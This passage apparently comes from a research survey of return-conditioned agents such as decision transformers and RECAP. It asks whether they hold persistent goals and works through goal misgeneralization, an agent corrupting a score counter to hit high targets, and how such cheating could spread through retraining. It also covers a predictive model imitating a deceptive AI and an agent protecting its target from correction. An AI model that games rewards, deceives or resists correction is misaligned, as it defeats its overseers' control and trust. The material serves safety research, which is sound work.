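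The policy is therefore conditioned on a type of behavior instead of a level of quality. A program sorts demonstrations into groups, such as folding attempts that begin by straightening the cloth, and assigns each group a token. During practice, the robot tries different approaches depending on the token it is given, and a small network learns which token to use in each starting situation.

Adding behavior tokens raised average success on a standard set of simulated tasks from 96.8% to 98.2%. On four real-robot tasks under familiar conditions, average success was 6.25 percentage points higher than with a similar method without the tokens. That is only five more successes in 80 attempts, so the real-robot evidence is weaker than the simulation results. Behavior tokens could probably be combined with quality labels, since the two address different problems.

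### Practicing many tasks at once

Each RECAP specialist practices a single task. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, asked whether a generalist can practice many tasks together and also improve at tasks it hasn't practiced. They started from π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, and trained it in simulation to pick up household objects. The number of training tasks ranged from one to 144. They compared three methods:

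- Filtered fine-tuning clones the robot's successful attempts.
- Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged. The policy proposes 32 actions, and a critic, a network that estimates the value of each action, picks the best.
- Off-policy generative policy optimization (OGPO) trains the policy to produce actions that the critic rates highly.

When the robot practiced several tasks together, OGPO outperformed filtered fine-tuning on them by 43–50 percentage points in success rate, and best-of-N outperformed it by 15–21 points. The critic also helped with unfamiliar tasks. Practicing only one task usually made the robot worse at picking up new objects, but practicing enough tasks raised success over the original policy by up to 58 points in new scenes and up to 39 points with new objects.

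Training with more objects improved performance with both new objects and new scenes, while training with one object in more scenes helped little with new objects. Transfer was strongest between objects of similar shape, such as spatulas and knives.

Changing the policy risked making it worse with unfamiliar objects. After training on 144 tasks, OGPO succeeded only 12% of the time with wine bottles, which were not among the training objects. The original policy did far better. Best-of-N, which changed only the choice among proposed actions, succeeded about 44% of the time.

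These results favor learned values over copying successes, but Korniak and colleagues' main experiments don't include a policy conditioned on advantage. The closest method they tested, advantage-weighted regression, did well. It did badly in Amin and colleagues' laundry test, mainly because the robot was slow. Korniak and colleagues measured success rates rather than throughput, so slowness would have lowered its score less.

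They also found that the best critic used temporal-difference learning and predicted a single value. Critics that predicted probabilities over a range of values did poorly with many tasks, although this design had helped Scaled Q-learning on Atari. RECAP's value network instead learns from recorded returns and predicts probabilities. But RECAP scales its returns to the length of each task, and its value network labels past actions instead of ranking new ones. A different value network might still improve RECAP's labels, particularly if one robot model practiced many tasks together.

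## Does an agent that takes its target as input have a goal of its own?

The engineers who run π0.7 always request a quality of 5, and the program that runs the Multi-Game Decision Transformer always favors high returns. Both systems reliably pursue success, but the request for it comes from outside the network. If that request changed, the network might follow the new one completely or keep pursuing some outcome of its own.

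Experiments show that most of a small decision transformer's behavior changes with its target, although some habits persist at every target. These experiments haven't found a persistent goal, but that is weak evidence that there isn't one, because few experiments have tested for one and the agents they studied can remember very little.

### How to test for a persistent goal

A trained network with fixed weights has a persistent goal if it pursues the same outcome across episodes, whatever prompt or target it is given. An experimenter can look for such a goal by varying the target, prompt and task, and recording which outcomes keep occurring.

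An agent can also repeat an outcome out of habit. In all hundred recorded episodes of the cave game, the player picked up a coin. A policy trained on those episodes would probably pick one up even when its target is zero, because it has seen no other behavior to copy. To tell a goal from a habit, the experimenter has to change the cave so that the usual moves no longer work, for example by moving the coin into a side passage.

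| What the figure does after the coin moves | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Goes into the side passage for the coin at every target | Persistent goal |
| Goes in only when the requested score requires the coin | Goal set by the target |
| Walks over the coin's old position at every target | Habit |
| Wanders or gets stuck | Lack of skill in the new cave |

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly distinguishes a policy that acts incompetently in unfamiliar conditions from one that competently advances an unintended goal, and only the second policy's behavior is evidence that it has a goal.

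Missing a target doesn't show that an agent has a goal of its own either. The simulated walker that scored far above every target may have had a network whose output depended little on the target. To test whether it had a goal of running fast, an experimenter could change the ground or the walker's legs, give it low targets, and see whether it found a new way to run fast.

### One line of code

The formula for expert action inference gives a precise reason to place much of the push toward high scores outside the network. Let h be the recent history, and let w(R) = exp[κ(R − R_low)/(R_high − R_low)] be the extra weight that the program gives to a return R. The program draws a return from the weighted forecast and then an action that fits it, so the overall probability of an action is

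π_κ(a | h) = Σ_R P(R | h) w(R) P(a | R, h) / Σ_R P(R | h) w(R).

When κ is zero, every weight is 1 and the denominator is also 1. That leaves

π_0(a | h) = Σ_R P(R | h) P(a | R, h) = P(a | h).

The last step is the law of total probability. P(a | h) is how often the recorded players took that action, whatever they went on to score, which is what behavior cloning learns. In the earlier example with possible returns of 10, 30 and 50, the same weights produce three different policies:

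| κ | Chance of drawing 10, 30 or 50 as the target | Chance of moving left |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 90%, 10%, 0.3% | 23% |
| 0 | 60%, 35%, 5% | 34% |
| 10 | 16%, 48%, 36% | 60% |

Lee and colleagues note that the formula leaves training "entirely unaffected". At κ = 0, their network would exactly match their separate cloning agent only if both had learned the recorded frequencies perfectly and the program didn't discard unlikely options. The result also holds only for a single decision, because targets from earlier moments can remain in the context and affect later decisions.

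The line of code that contains κ therefore pushes the agent to play better than the average recorded player. Some of the agent's skill still comes from the recordings, because they were made by DQN, which was trained to raise its score.

The formula also shows that κ can't change how often the agent does something unrelated to the return. Suppose the cave contains a bell that is worth no points, and nine players in ten ring it as they pass, whatever they go on to score. Then P(ring | R, h) is 0.9 for every return, and the formula gives 0.9 for every κ. If the network had copied a goal from the players, behavior of this kind would be a good place to look for it.

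### The case against a goal in the network

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that agents trained with reinforcement learning generally won't pursue reward, even though the training rewards high scores. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that collects a lot of reward and would reliably choose reward over completing the task if it could have only one.

Suppose a person presses a reward button to train a robot to put away trash. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the reward, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. The robot may later learn that the button produces reward, but training has never strengthened a tendency to press it. Turner therefore sees no reason to expect the robot to seize the button.

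In reply to the objection that training selects for agents that collect high reward, Turner argues that training selects just as strongly for whatever accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is always the only red object, training also favors agents that go to red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce humans whose aim is fitness.

In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't learn a model of the environment, such as PPO. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports the writer gwern's counterargument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The choice of algorithm matters. JOWA, for example, searches for reward while playing by comparing the predicted rewards of simulated moves.

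Return conditioning also falls outside Turner's setting. Its training uses the return only as a label and doesn't strengthen an action for earning reward, so it puts even less pressure on the agent to value reward for its own sake. But Turner's argument allows for other goals. The trash robot could come to pursue clean floors, and a game-playing network could come to pursue coins.

On LessWrong, porby (2023) makes a broader argument in *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?*, which calls a system goal agnostic if it meets two conditions. First, nobody can accurately describe it as having unconditional preferences about the outside world, because its preferences concern only which output to give for which input. Second, a random sample of its behavior has a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimizer that resists correction. A language model can meet these conditions and still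 play chess to win when the prompt calls for a strong player, because its preference for winning depends on the prompt.

An imaginary machine with a two-position switch shows why both conditions matter. One position runs InertBot, which does nothing, and the other runs DevilBot, which tries to produce the worst possible outcomes. The machine has no unconditional preferences, but it is dangerous whenever someone selects DevilBot. A language model is more like a machine whose switch has an enormous number of positions, almost none of which select DevilBot.

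According to porby, training a network to predict many different players tends to produce such a system. Suppose a network learns to predict both a chess player and a player of antichess, where the aim is to lose one's pieces. If it applies the preference for losing pieces to an ordinary chess game, it predicts the wrong move, and training weakens that tendency. As the variety of players grows, they have fewer preferences in common, so the network has less to learn as an unconditional preference.

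Training also scores each prediction separately, so it doesn't favor a network that distorts an early prediction to make later ones easier. The argument is even stronger for the Multi-Game Decision Transformer and Gato's main model, because their outputs during training never changed the recordings they learned from.

The argument from variety is weaker for Atari. Lee and colleagues' recordings all come from DQN agents that were learning to score, and none of these agents loses on purpose, as an antichess player does. Variety should keep a preference about bricks or mazes tied to the right game, but it gives less reason to expect a general preference for scoring to disappear. The return labels help, because a network that always predicted expert moves would mispredict beginners, but even a beginner that missed the ball was probably still following it.

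porby acknowledges this kind of limit. A network that perfectly predicted one person would not be goal agnostic, because it would act on that person's preferences. porby also expects more risk from fine-tuning with heavy reinforcement learning and a rare, distant reward, which leaves many possible goals open.

### The network and the program around it

The Multi-Game Decision Transformer looks more goal-directed when considered together with the program that chooses its targets, because the whole system pursues high scores in every game. In *One path to coherence* (2023), porby agrees that an ideal predictor inside an outer loop "constitutes another agent". In the comments on the FAQ, porby adds that such a system almost certainly won't be goal agnostic, even if the network inside it is.

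The remaining disagreement is about how much the distinction matters. A critic can say that only the behavior of the whole system affects the world. porby replies that two systems can do the same thing in one situation and behave very differently in another, so it matters where their ability comes from. With the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, an engineer can read κ, set it to zero and get roughly average play from the next move onward. If training had put the same preference into the weights, the engineer might have to find it and train it away.

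This advantage depends on humans keeping control of the setting. porby warns that DevilBot probably wouldn't let anyone switch it back. An Atari agent can only use a joystick and button, so it cannot change κ. An agent with access to its own computer might interfere with the setting if a request for a very high score led it to imitate or invent ways of protecting that request.

People also have reasons to build such wrappers. porby accepts that a system that strongly pursues a goal will outperform one that doesn't, but argues that strong optimizers are often useless because they are hard to aim. A commenter answers with the example of a trading company whose AI profits from insider trading. The company might tolerate this if the harm fell on others, or it might notice its mistake too late to reverse it. porby expects early failures to be visible enough to make companies more careful, but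 doesn't think this is guaranteed.

Another commenter has the opposite worry, that a powerful system with no goals of its own might cause a disaster because it has no reason to check the consequences of its actions. porby treats this as accidental misuse, in which people fail to turn the system into a sufficiently cautious agent.

### Copying the players' goals

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with *CoinRun*, a game in which the player dodges enemies to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran skillfully to the end and often missed the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that this can happen even when the goal is perfectly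 specified, as it was here, because the agent was rewarded if and only if it collected the coin.

A success rate alone may not show whether an agent is pursuing its target. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right end collected the coin in 59.1% of the test levels but ran straight past it in others. A baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, and the small difference could come from the trained agent's better skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

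These agents learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, but a return-conditioned network could make a similar mistake. Suppose it learns from *CoinRun* recordings in which the coin is always on the right. Every high-scoring episode ends there, so the network may treat a request for a high score as a request to run right. If a low target makes it stop or turn back, it has misinterpreted high targets rather than learned a goal of running right that persists across all targets.

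The network could also learn a persistent goal from the recordings. Suppose all the players tried to reach the right-hand end, and the low scorers fell into lava on the way. The network might then head right at every target, with the target affecting only how carefully it jumps. If it also found its way around new obstacles to get there, reaching the right-hand end would meet the definition of a persistent goal, and no choice of κ would remove that goal.

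More varied training reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were less likely to ignore the coin when it was placed randomly more often during training. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them throughout the level.

This fits porby's view that variety keeps preferences conditional, but only some kinds of variety help. Adding more beginners and experts who all run right wouldn't distinguish pursuing the coin from pursuing the end of the level. The recordings would need different coin positions or players with different aims. Gato's tasks offer more of this variety, since its demonstrators pursued many different outcomes with similar-looking robot arms. But Gato's filter kept mainly successful episodes, so the data varies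 little in whether the demonstrators succeeded.

### A world model is not a goal

An agent that can achieve many different goals must know something about how its environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*. They consider an agent given a goal of up to n steps, such as reaching one place and then another. Its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They show how to recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

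The method asks the agent to choose between two incompatible goals. Take a gamble that pays off 20% of the time, and give the agent these options:

- Press A, then win at most k of the next 100 gambles.
- Press B, then win more than k of them.

If k is 10, more than k wins is likelier, so a competent agent presses B. If k is 30, it presses A. The agent switches near k = 20, which reveals that the gamble pays off about 20% of the time. Anyone who sees only the button presses can therefore recover the probability. The guarantee is

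|estimated P − true P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

When the probability is 20%, δ is 0.1 and goals have up to 101 steps, the estimate is off by at most 6 percentage points. With goals of up to 1,001 steps, the maximum error falls to about 2 points. An agent that achieves only immediate outcomes need not contain a world model.

The original proof covers agents that always make the same choice in the same situation and see the full state of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, which brings the result closer to covering agents that sample their actions and see only a few frames. For agents that choose randomly, the proof requires δ to be below one half.

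The result still doesn't apply directly to the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, because that model's target is a number of points, not a sequence of places to reach. The result also requires a high level of competence, and decision transformers often miss their targets.

If future conditioned agents met the requirement, they would have to contain a world model, but that would not show that they had goals of their own. The proof takes the goal as given and derives the world model from the agent's behavior. An agent that opened the chest or left it closed, as asked, would need to know how the chest worked, but it wouldn't need to prefer either outcome.

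A world model makes a bad goal more dangerous. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* notes that an agent with a better model of its environment can plan more competently toward the wrong goal. For example, a network that only runs to the right may stop at a wall, but one that can predict the effects of its actions may find a way around it.

### What changes with the target

The simplest test is to give one trained network both a low target and a high one. *Decision Transformer Pocket*, a self-published model description, reports such a test in a corridor where a nearby reward is worth 0.4. To get more, the agent must walk away from that reward, find a key and open a door to a treasure. The network took the nearby reward in all 300 episodes with a target of 0.4 and the treasure in all 300 with a target of 1.0.

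A behavior-cloning network with no target couldn't switch between endings, and reached the desired one in 33.3% of episodes for one target and 66.7% for the other. It was also smaller, with 595 parameters to the decision transformer's 18,371. The result shows that neither ending was a persistent goal, but it covers only two targets in one tiny environment.

Bloom and Colognese (2023), in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, looked inside a network as well as at its behavior. Bloom, who did most of the work, trained a decision transformer with a single layer on recordings of a PPO agent as it learned. The agent moves around a grid with moving obstacles. Reaching a green square pays up to 1 point, and hitting a wall or an obstacle costs 1 point and ends the episode. The network's behavior depended on the target:

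| Behavior | Target −1 | Target 0 | Target 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids walls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids obstacles | No | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids the green square | Yes | Yes | No |

Reaching the green square was therefore not a persistent goal. But the agent avoided walls even when its target was −1, a score it could easily have achieved by walking into one.

Bloom traced much of this to a part of the network that processes the screen before combining it with the target. By a rough calculation, a wall directly ahead contributed −3.17 to the preference for moving forward over turning right, compared with 0.27 for an empty square and 1.42 for the green square. The avoidance looks more like a reflex than a plan. It may partly come from how the program represented objects as numbers, which gave walls an unusually high color value. However, Bloom later got mostly similar results with a better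 representation.

Bloom also disabled parts of the network to see which behaviors they controlled. The network has two attention heads, components that move information between its inputs. Without the first, the agent entered the green square from above even at a target of −1, and without the second, it walked into obstacles at a target of 0.9. The network seems to enter the green square by default, a tendency that the first head normally suppresses when the target is low and that behavior alone would not have revealed.

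The decision transformer also tended to move clockwise around the grid. Bloom thinks the PPO agent succeeded early by going clockwise, so clockwise routes dominated the training recordings. If so, the decision transformer copied a habit that had little to do with the requested score.

Bloom describes the analysis as a proof of concept. The network was easier to interpret because it saw only the current moment, chose among three actions and lacked some standard components. In a follow-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator*, Bloom trained a three-layer network to imitate an agent that reads an instruction and goes to one of two places. Such a network could help researchers study copied goals, because they know what the original agent was trying to do.

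### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

For a single decision, the method models an agent that chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected success at the goal). A β of zero gives random choices, and a larger β gives more reliable pursuit. The method finds the β that best predicts the real agent and calculates

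MEG = average log probability of the agent's actions − log(1 / number of possible actions).

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves toward a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best model's average log probability is −0.50, and random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69.

The instruction has to be part of the candidate goal when an agent takes one, as MacDermott and colleagues note. The cave shows why. Suppose users request 10 points and 1 point equally often. The original policy turns right 80% of the time at a target of 10 and 23% of the time at a target of 1. Compare it with a policy that turns right 80% of the time at both:

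| Candidate goal | Original policy | Policy that ignores the target |
|---|---|---|
| A high return, whatever the request | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| The requested return | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The original policy appears to have no goal unless the measure takes the requested target into account. The other policy appears to have a persistent goal, though an experimenter would still have to rule out a habit of turning right. Testing each target separately would be misleading, because MEG also counts reliably avoiding an outcome as goal-directed. The original policy would then score 0.19 for pursuing the high return at a target of 10 and 0.16 for avoiding it at a target of 1.

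MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on policies in a small grid with a cliff. Scores fell as they made the policies more random. When they enlarged the goal area, scores for the assigned goal also fell, because reaching it became easier and so gave less evidence of deliberate pursuit. But scores stayed high when MEG could search for the best-fitting goal, because the policies always headed for the nearest goal squares. MEG can therefore detect a narrower goal than the one the engineers assigned, which would be useful in a search for copied goals.

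An agent with a low score may still have a goal. It may pursue something that nobody thought to measure, or pursue its goal only in conditions that the test didn't include. Calculating the score may also take too much computation in large environments. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that studying a network's internal workings could eventually help with the first two problems.

### Short memories

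The Multi-Game Decision Transformer has a context of four frames and Gato has a context of 1,024 tokens, so each processes only a few moments of play at a time. They could still have a persistent goal, because the weights could store, for example, a tendency to pursue coins that is triggered whenever a coin appears on screen.

A short context makes it hard for an agent to carry out a long plan. After an obstacle interrupts it, the agent can resume only if the screen shows what remains to be done. It also can't use something it saw an hour ago to decide that a test is over and change its behavior. Failing to find such plans in agents with short contexts is therefore weak evidence that agents with longer memories, such as Vintix II, lack them.

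### Are these agents easier to align?

Lee and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that agents that make decisions based on reward could be easier to align with human values than agents that purely imitate data. κ gives the idea some support, since adjusting it changes how well the agent plays, and behavior cloning has no such control.

But the target controls only what the score measures. If high-scoring players cheat, asking for a high score will make the agent more likely to cheat. If players at every level share a harmful habit, changing the target won't remove it. Lee and colleagues' agent shows that setting a target can produce skilled play. To support the claim about alignment, researchers would also have to show that the agent follows requests for restraint and doesn't keep pursuing some other outcome when the target changes.

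## Can extreme targets or repeated training create persistent goals?

A return-conditioned network could become dangerous in use even if it learned no goal of its own from its recordings. A user might request a score that honest play can't reach, leading the network to copy whatever cheating would produce that score. Engineers might also train the network repeatedly on its own successes, which builds a preference for success into its weights, so the preference no longer depends on the request.

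An extreme target changes an agent's behavior only while the agent is conditioned on it. Repeated training can make the change permanent, but even a policy that always succeeds may be following a habit. Concluding that the agent has a persistent goal requires further assumptions, and there is little evidence for them in return-conditioned agents.

### Asking for more than honest play can earn

Suppose the highest legitimate return in a game is 60, which recorded players reached in a tenth of their episodes. A bug lets players corrupt the score counter so that it reads 100, which happened in one episode in 10,000. All other episodes scored less than 60.

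If a user fixes the target at 100, the policy always corrupts the counter, because that is how every recorded player got 100. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer's tilt is milder. With κ at 10, a return of 100 gets e^(10 × 40/120), or about 28, times the weight of a return of 60:

0.0001 × 28 / (0.0001 × 28 + 0.1) = 0.027

Between these two returns, the program therefore picks the corrupted one 2.7% of the time, up from 0.1% without the tilt. Raising κ to 21 would increase this to just over 50%, and raising it to 30 would increase it to 96%.

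When a target was reached by luck, the agent usually gets less than the user requested. Here it gets exactly the number requested, but by cheating, so the number no longer measures good play. Lowering the target to 60 stops the cheating in the next episode, so the cheating doesn't reflect a persistent goal. The damage could still last, for example if the counter stayed broken or the agent found a way to change its own target.

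If no recorded player earned the requested return, the result depends on how the network generalizes. *Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) gave very high targets to a policy controlling Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The score rose with the target up to a point, then leveled off. *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2024) found that setting the target too high could give poor and "sometimes catastrophic" results, but neither paper tested for cheating.

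### Who could have produced this?

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) makes a related argument about language models, which it treats as predictors of the world. A prompt indicates that a certain text exists, and the model infers what probably produced it. If the prompt describes an exceptionally strong chess game from 1990, the players were most likely brilliant humans, but if the game is from 2022, at least one player was almost certainly a computer. As AI improves, a request for outstanding work becomes more likely to make the model imitate an AI, possibly one that deceives people.

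Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 in 100,000 to humans solving a very hard research problem this year, and 1 in 10,000 to a deceptive AI existing that would publish a convincing fake solution. If the user prompts the model with the premise that a solution has appeared, a fake is ten times as likely as a real one, so the model writes the fake about 91% of the time. Adding more detail to the prompt may not help, since a capable deceiver could fake the details too. The user can specify only what people would observe, such as a published solution or a score of 100, and not whether it is genuine.

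Hubinger and colleagues argue that the model only has to have learned that such an AI could exist. It needs no examples of one in its training data and no superhuman ability of its own. Their evidence that models attribute text to AI is thin. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 ended an article about AI by attributing it to "an AI writer", and Hubinger and colleagues note that later training may have biased the model toward that answer. The argument also applies much less to a network trained only on Atari, which has learned nothing about deceptive AI and can cheat only in ways that its recordings suggest.

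### Asking for less

The simplest remedy Hubinger and colleagues consider is to set lower targets. A user could raise the target gradually, measure the results and stop when the results no longer improve. In the Hopper test, this would mean stopping where the score leveled off, because higher targets brought more risk and no better performance.

Decision transformers suit this approach because the user can request an exact level of reward. But the user can just as easily request far more reward than anyone has ever earned, so Hubinger and colleagues consider decision transformers more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning when used carelessly.

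Marks (2022), in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, distinguishes three ways of asking for high reward: a fixed amount, a percentile of past results, and a preference that grows exponentially with reward, like the Atari tilt. Marks prefers the percentile. In the example with the broken counter, the choice makes a large difference:

| Target | Episodes that cheat |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 60 | None |
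| Drawn from the best 5% of past episodes | 0.2% |
| Tilted with κ = 10, between 60 and 100 | 2.7% |
| Fixed at 100 | All |

Drawing from the best 5% can make any behavior at most 20 times as common as it was in the recordings. Human recordings also reflect values that the score leaves out. If no recorded person knocked over a vase, a policy that stays close to the recordings probably won't either, even if doing so would earn points.

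These limits offer less protection with repeated use. If 0.2% of episodes involve cheating, a user should expect one cheating episode in every 500. The limit also applies to each choice separately, so a program that draws a new target at every move could make a particular pair of moves up to 400 times as common, and longer sequences even more common. A commenter on Marks's post also argues that a series of individually human-like actions can add up to something no human would do.

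Another commenter worries that an agent with full control of the score could set it to exactly 60, making cheating the most reliable way to hit a moderate target. But reliability alone wouldn't make cheating common. Even if every corrupted counter read 60, cheating would produce that score in only 0.01% of the recorded episodes, compared with 10% for honest play, so a request for 60 would lead to cheating about 0.1% of the time. This protection depends on the mix of episodes in the recordings, which retraining changes.

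### Training on one's own successes

Suppose an agent has two buttons. The recorded players press the worse button 90% of the time and succeed 20% of the time when they do. The better button succeeds 80% of the time. A request for success leads the policy to press the better button with probability

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31.

An engineer now lets this policy play, collects its episodes and trains it on them. In the new recordings, players press the better button 31% of the time, so a request for success raises the probability to 0.64. Two more rounds raise it to 0.88 and 0.97. Each round multiplies the odds of the better button by 0.8/0.2, or 4, so after k rounds

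P(action) ∝ original P(action) × P(success | action)^k.

This is the formula behind RECAP's guidance, with k in place of β. So for a single decision, four rounds of retraining have the same effect as setting β to 4. Retraining changes the weights, though, while a user can lower β again.

### Relying on one's own later moves

Retraining has another effect in tasks that take several moves. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses.

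In one game, random players win half the time after opening with a heart but only a quarter of the time after opening with a diamond, because they then need two more diamonds and rarely choose both. A network trained on their games and conditioned on winning therefore opens with a heart two-thirds of the time. Yet whenever it opens with a diamond, it plays two more and wins. It chooses its first move as if a random player would make the rest. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch "predictor-policy incoherence". A larger network wouldn't fix it, because the network's predictions about the recorded players are already correct.

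Training on the network's own games does fix it. In these games, an opening diamond always leads to a win, so each round of training doubles the odds that the network opens with one. The probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5.

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly conditioning a policy on success and retraining it leads to an optimal policy in the limit. The proof requires a finite task that ends in either success or failure and a starting policy that gives every action some chance. "Optimal" here means most likely to achieve the requested result, so a policy asked for ten points in the gambling game would still gamble. The proof also assumes a single fixed request, unlike the example from Štrupl and colleagues, in which retraining brought no improvement.

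They also tested retraining on tic-tac-toe. They trained a small decision transformer on all 255,168 possible games, then had it play to win against a random opponent and retrained it twice on its own games. The table gives its average score, with half a point for a draw:

| | Before retraining | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Moves first, asked to win | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Moves first, no request | 0.57 | 0.77 |
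| Moves second, asked to win | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Moves second, no request | 0.33 | 0.32 |

After retraining, the network played better with no request than the original network had when asked to win. Some of the preference for winning had moved from the request into the weights. But this happened only when the network moved first, as it did in all the games it retrained on. This looks more like a habit than a general goal of winning, which should also have helped when the network moved second.

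Retraining also reduced self-delusion. In a padlock game, the recorded experts always knew the code, so the network learned that any switch an expert had flipped was now correct. It then treated its own guesses as correct too. Retraining it on its own attempts, with the failures labeled, reduced the measured delusion from 1.39 to 0.18, although its success rate barely changed (16.3% to 17.1%). Unlike the counterfactual teaching that Ortega and colleagues proposed, this method doesn't need an expert. The network only has to act and observe the results.

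Both flaws limit what an imitating agent can do. Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might leave them in on purpose to keep powerful models under control.

### When the target stops mattering

The two-button policy could in principle still fail on request, because its training includes failures with the correct label. But as the agent presses the worse button less and less, even its failures come mostly from the better one:

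| Use of the better button in the training data | When asked to succeed | When asked to fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 3% |
| 31% | 64% | 10% |
| 64% | 88% | 31% |
| 88% | 97% | 64% |
| 97% | 99% | 88% |

By the last row, the request has little effect on the policy, which presses the better button 88% of the time even when a user asks it to fail.

Zheng and colleagues saw something similar with their Online Decision Transformer. It first learns from recordings and then practices:

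1. The program fills a buffer with the best recorded episodes.
2. The agent plays an episode with a target of twice the expert's return.
3. The program replaces that target with the return the agent actually earned and swaps the episode for the oldest one in the buffer.
4. The network trains on the buffer, and the cycle repeats.

The agent samples its actions at random, and training keeps them varied enough for it to discover better ones. Practice raised the Hopper score from 67 to 98 on one dataset. Training must also replace the target with the return the agent actually earned, because without this step the agent soon stopped improving. *OnDeFog* (2026), which extends the method to cope with dropped frames, describes this step as correcting the gap between the requested and earned returns.

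Before practice, Hopper's score rose with the target until the target reached about 0.85 on the paper's scale. After practice, the score leveled off at a target of about 0.1, so almost any target produced nearly the same score. Zheng and colleagues say the network may have concentrated on a single policy.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing an outcome that persists at every target. But it covered only one task, and the robot's body and the ground stayed the same, so the test can't distinguish a goal of moving well from a habit of making certain movements. Repeated training also doesn't always maximize reward. Zheng and colleagues leave open whether their method always settles on a stable policy, and *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* found that the method did poorly on simple control tasks when it had no recordings to start from.

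RECAP's loop could have a similar effect. RECAP usually sets its threshold to pass a fixed share of the practice data, which raises the standard as the robot improves, but Amin and colleagues ran only one or two rounds per task. Running the final policy with "Advantage: negative" in its prompt would show how much its success still depends on the label.

### How a rare cheat could spread

Marks hoped that agents like the Online Decision Transformer could improve on human play while remaining safer than agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Because the Online Decision Transformer starts from human behavior and explores variations on it, new behavior should appear gradually enough for people to notice and correct it. But Marks acknowledged that such an agent could come to treat cheating as both normal and highly rewarded if it practiced for long enough.

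A commenter objected that one successful cheat could immediately change the agent's behavior. Marks replied by imagining a buffer of 10,000 episodes, only one of which involves cheating, and an agent that aims for the best 5%. The top 500 episodes then include 499 honest ones. Training wouldn't produce a network that always cheated, because it would predict those 499 very badly.

Marks is right about the first round, but the change then speeds up. Suppose the network learns the frequencies exactly and the agent replaces the whole buffer in each round. One cheating episode in the top 500 leads to 20 in the next buffer of 10,000. All 20 are in the new top 500, so the following buffer has 400, the next has 8,000, and the one after that has only cheating episodes. With the Atari tilt, and counting only returns of 60 and 100, the share of cheating episodes would go from 2.7% to 44% to 96% in three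 rounds.

Marks suggests always drawing half the training data from the original human recordings. This works well for the two buttons. The policy would settle at pressing the better button about 75% of the time when asked to succeed and 15% when asked to fail, so it would still respond to the request. Mixing in the recordings does much less to prevent the cheat. With the percentile target, the share of new episodes that cheat would rise from 0.2% to 2%, then 21%, then 100%.

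A fixed target of 60 would prevent the spread, because the cheating episodes earn 100 and so never serve as examples of how to earn 60. But the agent would also stop improving at 60. Marks also suggests that people penalize the first attempts at cheating, which requires them to recognize one of the 20 cheating episodes in a buffer of 10,000.

Marks's defense also depends on the program calculating the target from past episodes. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer instead draws its target from the network's forecast. If a single extreme score greatly changed that forecast, the agent's behavior could change as quickly as the commenter feared.

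### From high reward to a goal

After many rounds of training, the two-button policy maximizes reward by succeeding as often as possible, but it need not contain any representation of success. It learned to prefer one button, so if an engineer secretly swapped the buttons, it would keep pressing the same one and fail 80% of the time.

High reward also doesn't reveal where the preference for it is located. In an appendix, Marks shows that weighting whole episodes by an exponential of their reward produces the same behavior as a common form of reinforcement learning, which maximizes

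average reward − λ × distance from the original policy.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With the Atari tilt, λ would be 12 if the program chose one target per episode. An engineer could therefore get the same behavior by giving an unchanged network a tilted target or by retraining the network and giving it no target. Only the retrained network would keep the preference when the request changed.

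For repeated training to create a persistent goal, several more things would have to be true:

- The preference must work without the request, as it partly did in tic-tac-toe.
- The network must find new ways to reach the same outcome when its usual moves fail.
- Training must favor a network that pursues an outcome over one with a collection of habits that earn as much reward.

For a goal to lead an agent to protect itself from correction, the agent would also have to care about what happens after the current episode and understand that its actions can affect its later training.

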